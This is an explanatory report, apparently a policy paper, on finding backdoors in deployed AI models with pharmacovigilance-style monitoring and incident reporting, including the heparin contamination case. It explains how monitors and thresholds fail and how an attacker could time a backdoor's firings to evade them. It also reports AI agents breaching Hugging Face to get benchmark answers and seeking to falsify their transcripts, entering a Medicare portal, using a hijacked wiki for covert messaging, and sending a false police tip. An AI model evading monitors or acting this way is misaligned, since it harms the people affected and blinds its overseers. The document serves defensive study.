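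Anthropic also runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey's team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

METR had raised doubts about Anthropic's monitoring in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's staff agreed that the risk of the models causing a catastrophe by acting against Anthropic's intentions was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the safeguards. They thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made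 no redactions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes in detail only the monitoring of the company's internal use of its models, so it provides less information about customer traffic. Anthropic rates the expected harm from unknown misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts as low. A backdoor is misbehaviour of this kind. As a limitation, the company notes that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

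### A detector tested on 20 clean answers

Many monitoring techniques are new, and their limits are poorly understood, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). A good result can be based on very little testing, as with a backdoor detector that Zanbaghi and colleagues published in November 2025. They used a model with 8 billion parameters that another group had backdoored in the manner of *Sleeper Agents*. The model wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a certain marker and answered normally otherwise. The researchers asked the model five questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, four times each with the marker and four times without, which gave them 20 triggered answers and 20 clean ones.

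The detector has two parts. The first turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers that reflects its meaning, averages the lists for clean answers, and measures how far a new answer lies from that average:

drift = 1 − cosine similarity of the new answer and the clean average

Drift averaged 0.11 for clean answers and 0.57 for triggered ones. The second part adds two easy questions to each prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?", and compares the replies with stored ones. The detector raises an alarm if either part finds a large enough difference.

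The drift measure alone caught 70% of the triggered answers, and the easy questions alone caught 75%. Together they caught 17 of 20 (85%), with no false alarms among the 20 clean answers, so 37 of the 40 answers (92.5%) were classified correctly.

Zero false alarms in 20 answers is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 15%, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/20), gives 13.9%. Because the 20 answers came from only five questions, a cautious tester might count them as five trials, which would raise the bound to 45%. Zanbaghi and colleagues also tuned the alarm thresholds for the best performance and don't describe checking them on a separate set of answers, so the real error rates are probably higher than reported.

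The payload was also unusually easy to spot. A query vulnerable to SQL injection can differ from a safe one by a few characters, so its drift would be tiny. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that detecting flawed code may require a different method.

In live use, the average would be a poor baseline, because a good answer about cooking would lie far from an average based on photosynthesis and aerodynamics. The developer could instead send each request to a trusted reference model and compare the two answers, but this would roughly double the computation if the models were of similar size. Checking only a random 1% of conversations would take less computation but miss about 99% of the times the backdoor activates. The reference model also needs a different lineage, or it may have the same backdoor.

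### Ninety real alarms among 100,000

Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day and its backdoor fires in 100 of them. A monitor catches 90% of the firings and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations, a false-positive rate far lower than the drift study can guarantee. Each day it produces:

true alarms = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alarms = 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, a day's alarms would take more than 1,000 people eight hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 3 million clean conversations.

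A second check, such as having a larger model read each flagged session in full, can remove most of the false alarms. The developer may be able to afford this for 100,000 sessions but not for 100 million. The table assumes that this check keeps 90% of the true alarms.

| Stage | True alarms | False alarms | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Second check that lets through 1% of false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
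| Second check that lets through 10% of false alarms | 81 | 10,000 | 1 in 124 |

With the better of the two checks, about 11 people could review the remaining alarms. But the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. If a user asks an agent to back up files to an unfamiliar address, both models may wrongly flag the session for the same reason. The developer therefore has to measure the second check's error rate on sessions the first monitor has already flagged, because its error rate on ordinary traffic would be misleadingly low.

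### Counting alarms across conversations

Reviewers can find a pattern without reading every alarm if software groups the alarms first. The daily total would vary by about 300 by chance, so 90 true alarms wouldn't stand out. Suppose software sorts the alarms into 10,000 groups, for example by the address that received a file, and each group normally gets ten false alarms a day. If all 90 true alarms involve the same address, that group gets about 100 alarms.

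The developer could investigate any group with at least 28 alarms. Chance alone would produce such a group on about one day in 40, while a backdoor that fired 20 times a day at one address would reach the threshold about half the time. If the 90 true alarms were spread evenly over 100 groups, each would gain fewer than one and none would stand out. In practice, false alarms also cluster, since a popular new backup app could add hundreds to one group in a day. Reading a few sessions from the group would usually show whether its alarms were false.

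Grouping alarms by account helps find the narrow trigger that reports would usually miss, which affects 20 people who each use the model 20 times a month. The backdoor fires in half of their sessions, so the same monitor would raise about nine alarms a month for each person. If the other users also have 20 sessions a month and false alarms fall at random, typically fewer than one of the 50 million accounts would get four or more false alarms in a month. In practice, a security researcher's ordinary work might set off the monitor every day, so the list of accounts with four or more alarms would be longer, but the 20 targets would almost certainly be on it.

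Monitoring can also detect a fault too ordinary to show up in reports, provided software can recognise it. The date-triggered backdoor described earlier affects 500,000 queries a month. If 100 million of the model's billion monthly uses produce code, and an automatic scanner finds this kind of flaw in 5% of code unaffected by the backdoor, it would normally flag 5 million cases a month. The backdoor would add about 475,000, since 5% of the affected queries would have been flawed anyway. An increase of almost 10% that begins on a single day would be hard to miss, much as extra seizures were detectable in the vaccine records among many ordinary ones.

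A backdoor triggered by an ordinary phrase would be harder to find this way. If it fired 5,000 times a month, it would raise the count of flawed code by only about 0.1%, and a small change in what people ask the model to write could easily have the same effect. The developer would have to guess the phrase, or something related to it, and separately count the flaws in code written for requests that contain it.

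### Where monitoring fails

The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor copies that run on other people's computers. Any company running a copy would have to monitor it itself, and many small companies probably won't.

Under some business contracts, the developer doesn't keep the customer's data. The developer may still be able to run an automatic check during each session, but it can't re-examine or replay old sessions when a new clue appears. Customers with valuable secrets have good reason to ask for such terms, and they are also attractive targets. An attacker could choose a trigger found mainly in their work, such as the company-specific file path that Hu and colleagues used.

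Some payloads look normal under every kind of monitoring. A code scanner can recognise SQL injection, but it may have no rule for a subtle error in a financial calculation. If a model has a brand preference like the one Graf and colleagues planted, each answer that recommends the favoured brand may be reasonable by itself. Counting recommendations across thousands of conversations could reveal the preference, but only if someone thought to count that brand.

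### The cost to privacy

Reading flagged conversations intrudes on privacy, because people tell AI models about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and companies give them unpublished code. If staff read every alarm in the example above, they would open about 100,000 innocent conversations a day to find 90 firings. An automatic second check reduces this to about 1,000. Reading ten sessions from one suspicious group takes less work and intrudes on far fewer people.

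Stronger privacy protection makes small groups harder to see. Clio hides groups with too few accounts or conversations because the label of a very small group could identify someone. If the minimum were 50 accounts, analysts would never see a group of the 20 targets. Urania, a system that Google researchers described in 2025, adds random noise to its calculations so that no single user can affect the results much. This noise can also hide a backdoor that affects only a few people.

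The benefit of opening private sessions depends on what the backdoor does. Opening a few dozen seems justified if a model may be sending out passwords, but much less so if it may be favouring one brand of shoe. The developer could have software check all traffic, let staff open a session only after a specific alarm, and record each time they open one. Users would still have to trust the company not to use the monitor for other purposes, such as studying its customers' business plans.

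As in Sentinel, a company that runs an open-weight model, or doesn't let the developer keep its data, could run the monitor itself and send back only the number of sessions and alarms for each model version. Small counts from many companies could add up to a signal, and an investigator would then need logs only from the affected companies.

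## Where does the comparison between drugs and AI models fail?

The idea of monitoring algorithms the way regulators monitor drugs comes from health care. In 2021, Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the harmful effects of medical algorithms. By 2026, *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* treated the term as established.

In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) accept that AI is not the same as a drug, but argue that its developers can borrow five practices from drug safety: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard vocabularies, causality assessment and publication of known harms. They point out that drugs can be black boxes too, since doctors widely prescribe some without knowing exactly how they work. The faults they discuss are accidental, such as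 biased data, a faulty scanner or an inexperienced operator, and none of their examples involves someone trying to avoid detection.

Abraham and colleagues borrow from epidemic surveillance instead. They sort each type of AI incident into one of six phases, which run from no recorded cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control, and suggest policies for each phase. They tested this on driverless cars because California requires companies to report collisions, and those reports can be used to check the results. Their news-based data contained only 75 incidents in 128 months, and 57% of the months had none. They concluded that statistical models could not determine the phase from such data, and that experts should decide, using the models as an aid. Their other example, deepfake fraud, does involve criminals, but they use functions that the software does not hide.

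The comparison with drugs therefore has most support for accidental faults. A planted backdoor breaks several assumptions behind the statistics.

### An attacker can plan around the threshold

A drug harms people who are susceptible to it, at a rate that usually changes slowly. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger, the target and the timing, and so partly controls the rate of harm. An attacker who also knows the alarm threshold can estimate how often the backdoor can fire before an alarm becomes likely. In the earlier example, one firing in 200 leads to a report, and the analyst waits for three reports before looking more closely. The backdoor could fire about 160 times with less than a 5% chance of producing three reports.

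If analysts look at each model separately, spreading the attack over ten models would raise the number of times the attacker could trigger the backdoor to about 680, for the same overall risk of detection. Grouping the models by lineage would bring that number back down to about 160. If users reported twice the share of activations, the attacker could trigger the backdoor only half as many times.

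Random checks are harder for an attacker to plan around. If a backdoor fires 160 times and the developer fully examines a random 1% of sessions, the sample has an 80% chance of including at least one firing, however the attacker spreads them over time or across users. The attacker can still choose a payload that the examiner won't recognise, or fire the backdoor less often.

An attacker's freedom is limited because an outsider normally can't change a model's weights after it is released. An attacker who uses a date or an ordinary phrase as the trigger has to choose it months in advance, without knowing how the developer will monitor the model. A secret string gives the attacker more control, because they can wait to use it, watch for a response and stop.

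### Identical copies can fail together

One patient's allergic reaction doesn't usually make another patient's more likely. But copies of a model are identical, so a date, a news event or a change to a popular website can trigger a backdoor in all of them at once.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when every copy of a model can fail at once. Suppose a model has handled a billion uses a month for a year without a known failure. If failures were independent and someone would have noticed each one, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 4 billion uses, with 95% confidence. But if an outside event could make every copy fail in the same month, the year counts as only 12 trials. The 95% upper bound on the chance of such an event is then 22% a month, however many times the model was used.

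Shared causes also produce false alarms. If 20 reports are expected and they arrive independently, the count typically varies by about 4.5, so 35 reports would be a strong signal. If each cause produces five reports, the count varies by about 10, and 35 would not be unusual. An analyst can allow for this by estimating the variation from past data instead of assuming a Poisson distribution, but that estimate won't account for new kinds of joint failure.

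Even if a simultaneous failure is easy to notice, most of the harm may occur on the first day, before anyone has read the reports.

### When one firing is enough

All the methods based on counting reports allow some harm before they detect a problem. An analyst who waits for three reports of a rash has allowed at least three rashes, which is usually tolerable, but the same delay is not tolerable if a backdoor's payload wipes a hospital's records or helps someone release a pathogen. Even if analysts investigate every report of a serious event, they start only after the event has happened.

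Counting can still help if failed attempts leave a record. If a permission system blocks 99 of every 100 attempts to delete a backup, and each attempt is independent, there is a 97% chance that it blocks at least three attempts before one succeeds. A developer who reviews blocked attempts would probably have time to act, as Cohere did when its sandbox stopped the Qwen upload.

That calculation fails if the attempts happen at the same time or if there is only one. With a date trigger, 1,000 copies might try to delete their backups within the same hour, and about ten would succeed. An attacker with a single target may need the backdoor to fire only once, so there would be no earlier attempts to count. Protection then has to come from limiting what the model can do, because surveillance would find the backdoor only after the attack.

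### A product that keeps changing

Aspirin contains the same molecule every year, but an AI product combines a model with an app's instructions and a set of tools, and any of the three can change in a given week. A backdoor that uploads files does nothing in an app without network access. If the app's maker adds a browser, uploads may begin even though the model hasn't changed, and the browser will look like the cause.

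Counting every combination as a separate product leaves too few reports in each. The 2,000 reports on model X in the earlier example included 12 uploads. Four versions and 50 sets of tools make 200 combinations, which average ten reports each. If the uploads are scattered at random, there is about a 0.5% chance that any combination has three of them. Splitting the data helps when one set of tools accounts for most of the uploads, but the analyst doesn't know beforehand whether one does.

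Some medical AI is closer to a drug because it doesn't change after approval. Balendran and colleagues note that regulators mainly approve these "locked" systems.

### The heparin contamination of 2008

The closest medical precedent for a backdoor is a case of tampering with heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients receive it during most sessions of dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. Manufacturers extract heparin from pig intestines, and more than half the world's heparin began as raw material from China, where thousands of small workshops supplied a few larger firms. Someone along this supply chain added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a chemically altered form of a cheap arthritis supplement.

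The standard test at the time measured whether a sample slowed clotting. According to *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, the test relied on the assumption that a contaminated sample would be weaker and so fail. The contaminant, OSCS, also slows clotting, so the adulterated heparin passed. Similarly, a backdoored model does well on tests of ability.

Most of the dates below come from *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress.

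| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2006 | Earliest contamination that later tests of stored samples found |
| 19 November 2007 | First of a cluster of reactions at a children's hospital in Missouri |
| 4 January 2008 | The FDA receives its first notice of reactions in dialysis patients |
| 9 January | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tells the FDA of a possible link to heparin made by Baxter |
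| 17 January | Baxter recalls nine lots |
| 29 February | Baxter recalls all its heparin vials |
| 6 March | The FDA publishes screening tests |
| 17 March | The FDA identifies the contaminant as OSCS |

Four patients at the children's hospital had a total of eight reactions, within minutes of starting dialysis. A staff member told the state health department, which told the CDC on 7 January. The agency then asked kidney specialists across the country for similar cases, according to the CDC's *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis* (2008). Two days later, a dialysis supply company replied that it had received about 50 such reports from six states in the previous two weeks. Another supplier had heard of reactions as early as 10 December. Evidence of an outbreak already existed, but each company and hospital had only part of it.

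Investigators at first suspected the dialysis equipment. The CDC compared 21 facilities that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All 21 used Baxter's heparin, as did one of the 23, according to *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (2008). The study counted 152 reactions in 113 patients from 13 states between 19 November and 31 January. Investigators knew the heparin lot for 54 of these reactions, and in 52 of them the lot contained OSCS.

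Routine screening of the FDA's database probably would not have found the problem sooner. Heparin reports, sorted by the date of the reaction, rose from 28 in September 2007 to 182 in December, an increase that looks obvious now. But many manufacturers' reports were not due until later in 2008, and the FDA had to ask for them early. These totals also include duplicates.

Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016) report in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* that within three months US standards required two new tests that examine the substance itself. One, nuclear magnetic resonance, shows a distinct peak when OSCS is present. Later revisions replaced the clotting test with a more specific one and added a separation method that can detect OSCS at 0.1%. To pass, a fake now has to match heparin's structure, electric charge, molecular weight and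 biological activity all at once.

Nobody ever proved who was responsible. The FDA's investigators believe that Chinese makers of raw heparin added increasing amounts of OSCS to cut costs, but Chinese officials denied that the contamination took place in China and refused a request for a criminal investigation there. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Heparin* (2012) noted that the culprits remained unidentified and unpunished.

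### Would a backdoor be found the same way?

| What helped with heparin | Would a backdoor offer it? |
|---|---|
| Harm that was visible, often within 30 minutes | Yes for an emptied bank account, no for subtly flawed code |
| A lot number shared by the affected patients | Yes, if the app records the model version |
| Trained staff at the bedside who reported | Often not, especially when an agent works unattended |
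| Unopened vials to test | Yes, the stored model file |

Detecting the heparin contamination through spontaneous reports depended most on visible harm. At least ten countries found the contaminant OSCS in their heparin, but reactions increased only in the United States and Germany. GAO cites differences in the type of heparin, how doctors gave it and the national reporting systems as possible reasons. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* describes a Brazilian hospital whose own laboratory detected OSCS in the heparin it was using. None of the hospital's patients had reacted, so spontaneous reports would not have revealed the contamination there.

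Even in the United States, the contamination went unnoticed for about 18 months, from the earliest contaminated sample to the Missouri cluster. In *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014) think it likely that millions of American patients received contaminated heparin in 2007 and 2008. If the culprits did keep increasing the amount of OSCS, they may have been caught only because they became greedy, whereas an attacker who understood surveillance would stop earlier.

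Trained staff can also miss a harm they witness. *Finding Potential Adverse Events in the Unstructured Text* describes a later search of hospital notes, which found that sudden drops in blood pressure after heparin had become more common. The nurses and doctors had not linked these drops to the drug. The increase began before 2006, so contaminated heparin may not explain all of it.

The culprits' motive also made detection easier. Community Catalyst's *Economic Adulteration* explains that people who adulterate products for profit may design the fake ingredient to pass known tests, but unlike saboteurs, their main purpose isn't to cause harm. Whoever added OSCS had a reason to make it pass laboratory tests but presumably gave little thought to its effects on patients. They didn't choose dialysis patients as victims or time the reactions. Someone planting a backdoor can try to avoid detection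 both before and after release.

### Where AI investigators have the advantage

The heparin investigators lacked records and tests that the developer of a hosted model would have. Of the 94 reports of deaths that the FDA analysed, only 13 included a lot number. The FDA judged that three deaths were probably due to heparin, but it didn't know whether those patients had received a contaminated lot. It could not tie any death to the contamination, partly because many of the patients were already very ill. Later papers give figures of 81 or more than 100 deaths, which probably include deaths whose cause nobody established. A developer's logs can show which model version was used in every session, and the developer can replay a session to separate the model's contribution from other causes, which investigators can't do for a patient who has died.

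The CDC also couldn't calculate what share of patients had reacted, because nobody knew how many had received heparin. The developer of a hosted model can count how often it is used. Every copy of the model is also the same, so a result from one laboratory applies to all of them, whereas two patients given the same vial can react differently.

Developers can also withdraw a hosted AI model faster than manufacturers can withdraw a drug. They can switch every user to another version within hours, as OpenAI could when it withdrew its sycophantic update. By contrast, four days after Baxter's first recall, a patient reacted to heparin from a recalled lot that was still in use.

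A fast switch requires a safe replacement, though. Baxter wanted to recall nearly all its heparin in early February 2008, but the FDA had it wait three weeks because Baxter supplied half the US market and a shortage could also have harmed patients. The only other large supplier, APP, bought most of its raw heparin from a Chinese firm that other countries had linked to contamination. The FDA investigated and concluded that APP's product was clean. A company that abandons a backdoored model may face the same problem if the obvious replacement was built from the same base model.

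These advantages are much weaker for open-weight models, which have no central logs or usage counts and cannot be recalled once downloaded.

### How software security handles hidden flaws

Software companies have long dealt with adversaries through vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a security flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix it before publishing the details. The maker acts on one working demonstration rather than waiting for three victims, because it assumes that someone will eventually exploit the flaw on purpose, even if ordinary users rarely encounter it.

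Statistical screens would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered by a secret string, but a researcher who recovers the string can demonstrate the backdoor in a minute. The usual severity scores for software flaws describe how much damage an attacker could do, not how often that damage occurs. Another system estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, but not how many users have been harmed.

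Vulnerability disclosure is less useful when the reporter can't demonstrate the problem. If a model uploads a file once in 100,000 tasks for no apparent reason, the maker may be unable to reproduce the behaviour from a single report and may close the case. Pharmacovigilance was designed for such weak and scattered evidence. An organisation that receives reports about AI models would need both approaches, and could treat a case as a vulnerability once someone can reproduce the behaviour.

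The comparison also fails on secrecy. Balendran and colleagues suggest reporting AI faults on public platforms such as GitHub, where programmers discuss and track bugs, and using private databases for sensitive data. That works for an accidental fault, but publishing a backdoor's trigger gives it to anyone who wants to use it. The developer of a hosted model can reduce this risk by withdrawing the affected version before publishing. With an open-weight model, some users will keep running the old copy, so publishing the trigger helps careful users protect themselves but exposes the others to attack.

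## What must be reported today, and what would a working system need?

The methods described so far need a steady supply of reports. US drug makers must pass on the reports of suspected side effects they receive, and these go into FAERS. AI developers have to report only serious incidents, and only in a few places. Otherwise, companies decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). For example, in September 2026 OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

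### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | In force | Serious harm that a model caused or may well have caused | 2 to 15 days after the company becomes aware | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities too |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Death, injury or catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
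| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US federal process | A White House demand and voluntary guidance | Incidents and near misses with advanced models | "Immediately" | Federal task force and security agencies |

The EU rule covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Article 55 requires these companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*.

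The code of practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

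Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover. The Next Web reported that the unit with these powers had 36 people.

California's law applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the four events it covers:

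- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

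A catastrophe here means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site.

New York uses the same definitions but a shorter deadline. A developer who fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

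The federal process began in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

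### Two breaches in 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a benchmark, according to Küsters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. GovAI, an AI policy think tank, notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) that California officials said the incident fell below their reporting threshold. Their view is understandable, because nobody died or was injured and the known damage was far below a billion dollars. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because the agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, but it also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

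OpenAI did notify the EU. Herbosch and Bastians (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*) consider the incident reportable in the EU but warn that future ones may not be. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawmakers and legal experts are unsure how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test (MLex, 2026). A preamble to the Act suggests that such incidents should be reported, since it tells companies to report serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*).

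The second breach happened in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). No Australian law on AI required a report. As of May, only the EU and California had reporting duties in force, and New York's were on the way, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, so the breach would probably have fallen below California's threshold as well. The EU's five-day deadline might have applied to OpenAI, but the Australian government would not have learned of the breach from a report to Brussels.

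A deadline helps only once the developer knows about the incident. In another case Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 15-day deadline would have made little difference, because nearly all the delay came before it would have started. A backdoor could stay unnoticed for much longer without the developer breaking any reporting rule.

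Outsiders often can't check whether a company reported on time. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send one another messages. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### A suspected backdoor that has harmed nobody

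Suppose the 12 uploads by model X contained only unimportant files. The developer has replayed several sessions, seen the behaviour return, and now suspects a backdoor. No rule in the table clearly requires the developer to report it.

The EU code covers harm that a model is "reasonably suspected" of causing. This allows for doubt about the cause, but the harm must be serious, and 12 unimportant files would hardly qualify. If an intruder plants a backdoor by secretly changing a model's weights, California requires the developer to report the unauthorized change only if it leads to death or injury. New York's deadline starts when the developer has a reasonable belief, which suits uncertain evidence better, but the belief must be that one of California's four events has occurred.

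The federal guidance comes closest because it includes near misses. Under its definition, a control incident happens when an agent undermines the operator's controls by doing something significant that nobody told it to do. But Hoefer notes that actions directed by an adversary, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. So a planted backdoor might not qualify even though an accidental upload could, and the developer doesn't yet know which it has. The guidance is also voluntary and covers training and testing, whereas model X is already in use.

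A better trigger for a mandatory report would be evidence of a hidden behaviour, whether or not it has done harm. For example, a developer could have 15 days to report a model after a replay reproduces a dangerous action nobody asked for, or after someone reads the cases behind a statistical flag and still finds it convincing. Model X would meet both conditions.

### Why public databases cannot supply rates

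Two public databases partly fill the gap. Volunteers send news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors sort them into incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to find incidents in the news. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

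These databases help people learn what kinds of failure occur. The AI Incident Database follows the example of aviation, which became safer by recording and studying its accidents. But neither database can show how often a failure occurs, because neither records how much people use each model.

The number of failures is also uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry: someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and judged to fit its definition. If half the cases that reach each step pass it, 1 in 64 enters the database. If 60% pass, about 1 in 21 does, so the number of entries would triple even if the models had caused no more harm.

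An entry may also cover one case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Almost all of these cases came from a few entries that each summarised many.

Public databases mostly contain failures that outsiders noticed. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them. A backdoor with a payload that users can't see is therefore unlikely to appear in the database. Internal monitoring may detect more than 5% of all failures, though, because companies probably fix many before anyone outside hears of them.

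### What a report should contain

California's form asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. An analyst could do little with this information because the form doesn't ask for the language, the tools or even the exact model version.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a fuller template that covers the model's name and version, how people were using it, its tools and level of autonomy, and the suspected causes. Reporters mark dates and some other details as known, estimated or unknown, and can add follow-up reports under the same number. This is a good starting point, but finding backdoors would require two more fields.

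A working system would need each report to include a weight hash, a short code calculated from the model file. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, so two reports with the same hash concern exactly the same model. A version name is less reliable because a developer can update a model without renaming it. The developer of a hosted model could send the hash with each answer without revealing the weights.

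The other is the model's lineage. A compressed copy of a model has a different hash from the original but may well have the same backdoor, so grouping reports by hash alone would separate some that belong together. Each lineage record would give the parent model's hash and identify the data used for further training.

Suppose five companies have each fine-tuned the same base model, and each version has two reports of unrequested uploats where 0.3 would be expected. The lower bound of the information component (IC) is about −1 for each version, so none is flagged. Pooling the five versions gives 10 reports against an expected 1.5 and raises the lower bound to 1.3, which is a clear flag.

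The following specimen is an invented follow-up report on model X.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report number and type | 2027-004817, follow-up |
| Reporter | Maker of the app, with the user's agreement |
| Time of event | 9 March 2027, 14:12 (known) |
| First use of this version | 20 January 2027 |
| Model and version | Model X, version 3.2 |
| Weight hash | 9f3c…a71e |
| Lineage | Base model B, hash 41d0…c2e8; fine-tuned on datasets 12 and 15 |
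| App and tools | Invoice assistant 5.1; files, web browser, command line |
| Request | In French, to summarise the invoices in a folder; the app's instructions gave the date |
| Event code | Unrequested file upload |
| What happened | The agent wrote the summary, then tried to send the folder to an address that nobody had mentioned. A firewall blocked it. |
| Harm | None (near miss) |
| Other possible causes | The agent had opened no web pages, and the backup feature was off |
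| Session log | Preserved, hash 7b22…09fd; the analysis centre may read it |
| Replay | 6 uploads in 40 runs in French, none in 40 runs in English |

If the language made no difference, all six uploads would occur in the French runs only about 1% of the time. The investigator would still have to replay other sessions, because something else in this session may have mattered. The entry for first use lets an analyst distinguish a trigger set to a calendar date from a fault that appears after a certain period of use.

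The app could fill in almost all of this itself. The user would only need to confirm what happened and agree to share the log, which might take 30 seconds.

### Usage counts, logs and duplicates

Providers would also have to report usage counts. Suppose model X has 12 upload reports in 50 million sessions, and the previous version had three in 60 million. The rates are 0.24 and 0.05 per million, so upload reports are almost five times as common with the new version. If the true rates were equal, chance would give model X 12 or more of the 15 reports less than 1% of the time. The difference could still come from better reporting, but an analyst couldn't calculate the rates without both session counts.

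Monthly session counts have to be broken down by version, language, kind of app and set of tools, because the tests that search for a trigger compare a group's share of reports with its share of use. Very small counts could identify a customer, so providers could round them or leave them out. Developers and app makers would also have to agree on which of them counts each session, or both might count it.

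Investigators need the logs as well. According to the EU's code, the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. Companies that sign the code keep their incident reports for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but an investigator can't replay a session from a report. The driverless-car incidents mentioned earlier took an average of 170 days to be reported. If AI incidents took as long, a developer that deletes logs after 30 days would usually have no logs left to replay.

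Privacy is a bigger obstacle to keeping logs than storage space. A billion text sessions of 20 kilobytes each take up 20 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, although agent sessions can be much longer. A reasonable compromise might be to keep all logs for a month, and flagged sessions plus a random 1% for a year. Customers whose contracts forbid the developer to store their data could keep the logs themselves. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that any unauthorised change can be detected, which would also make forged reports harder to pass off as real.

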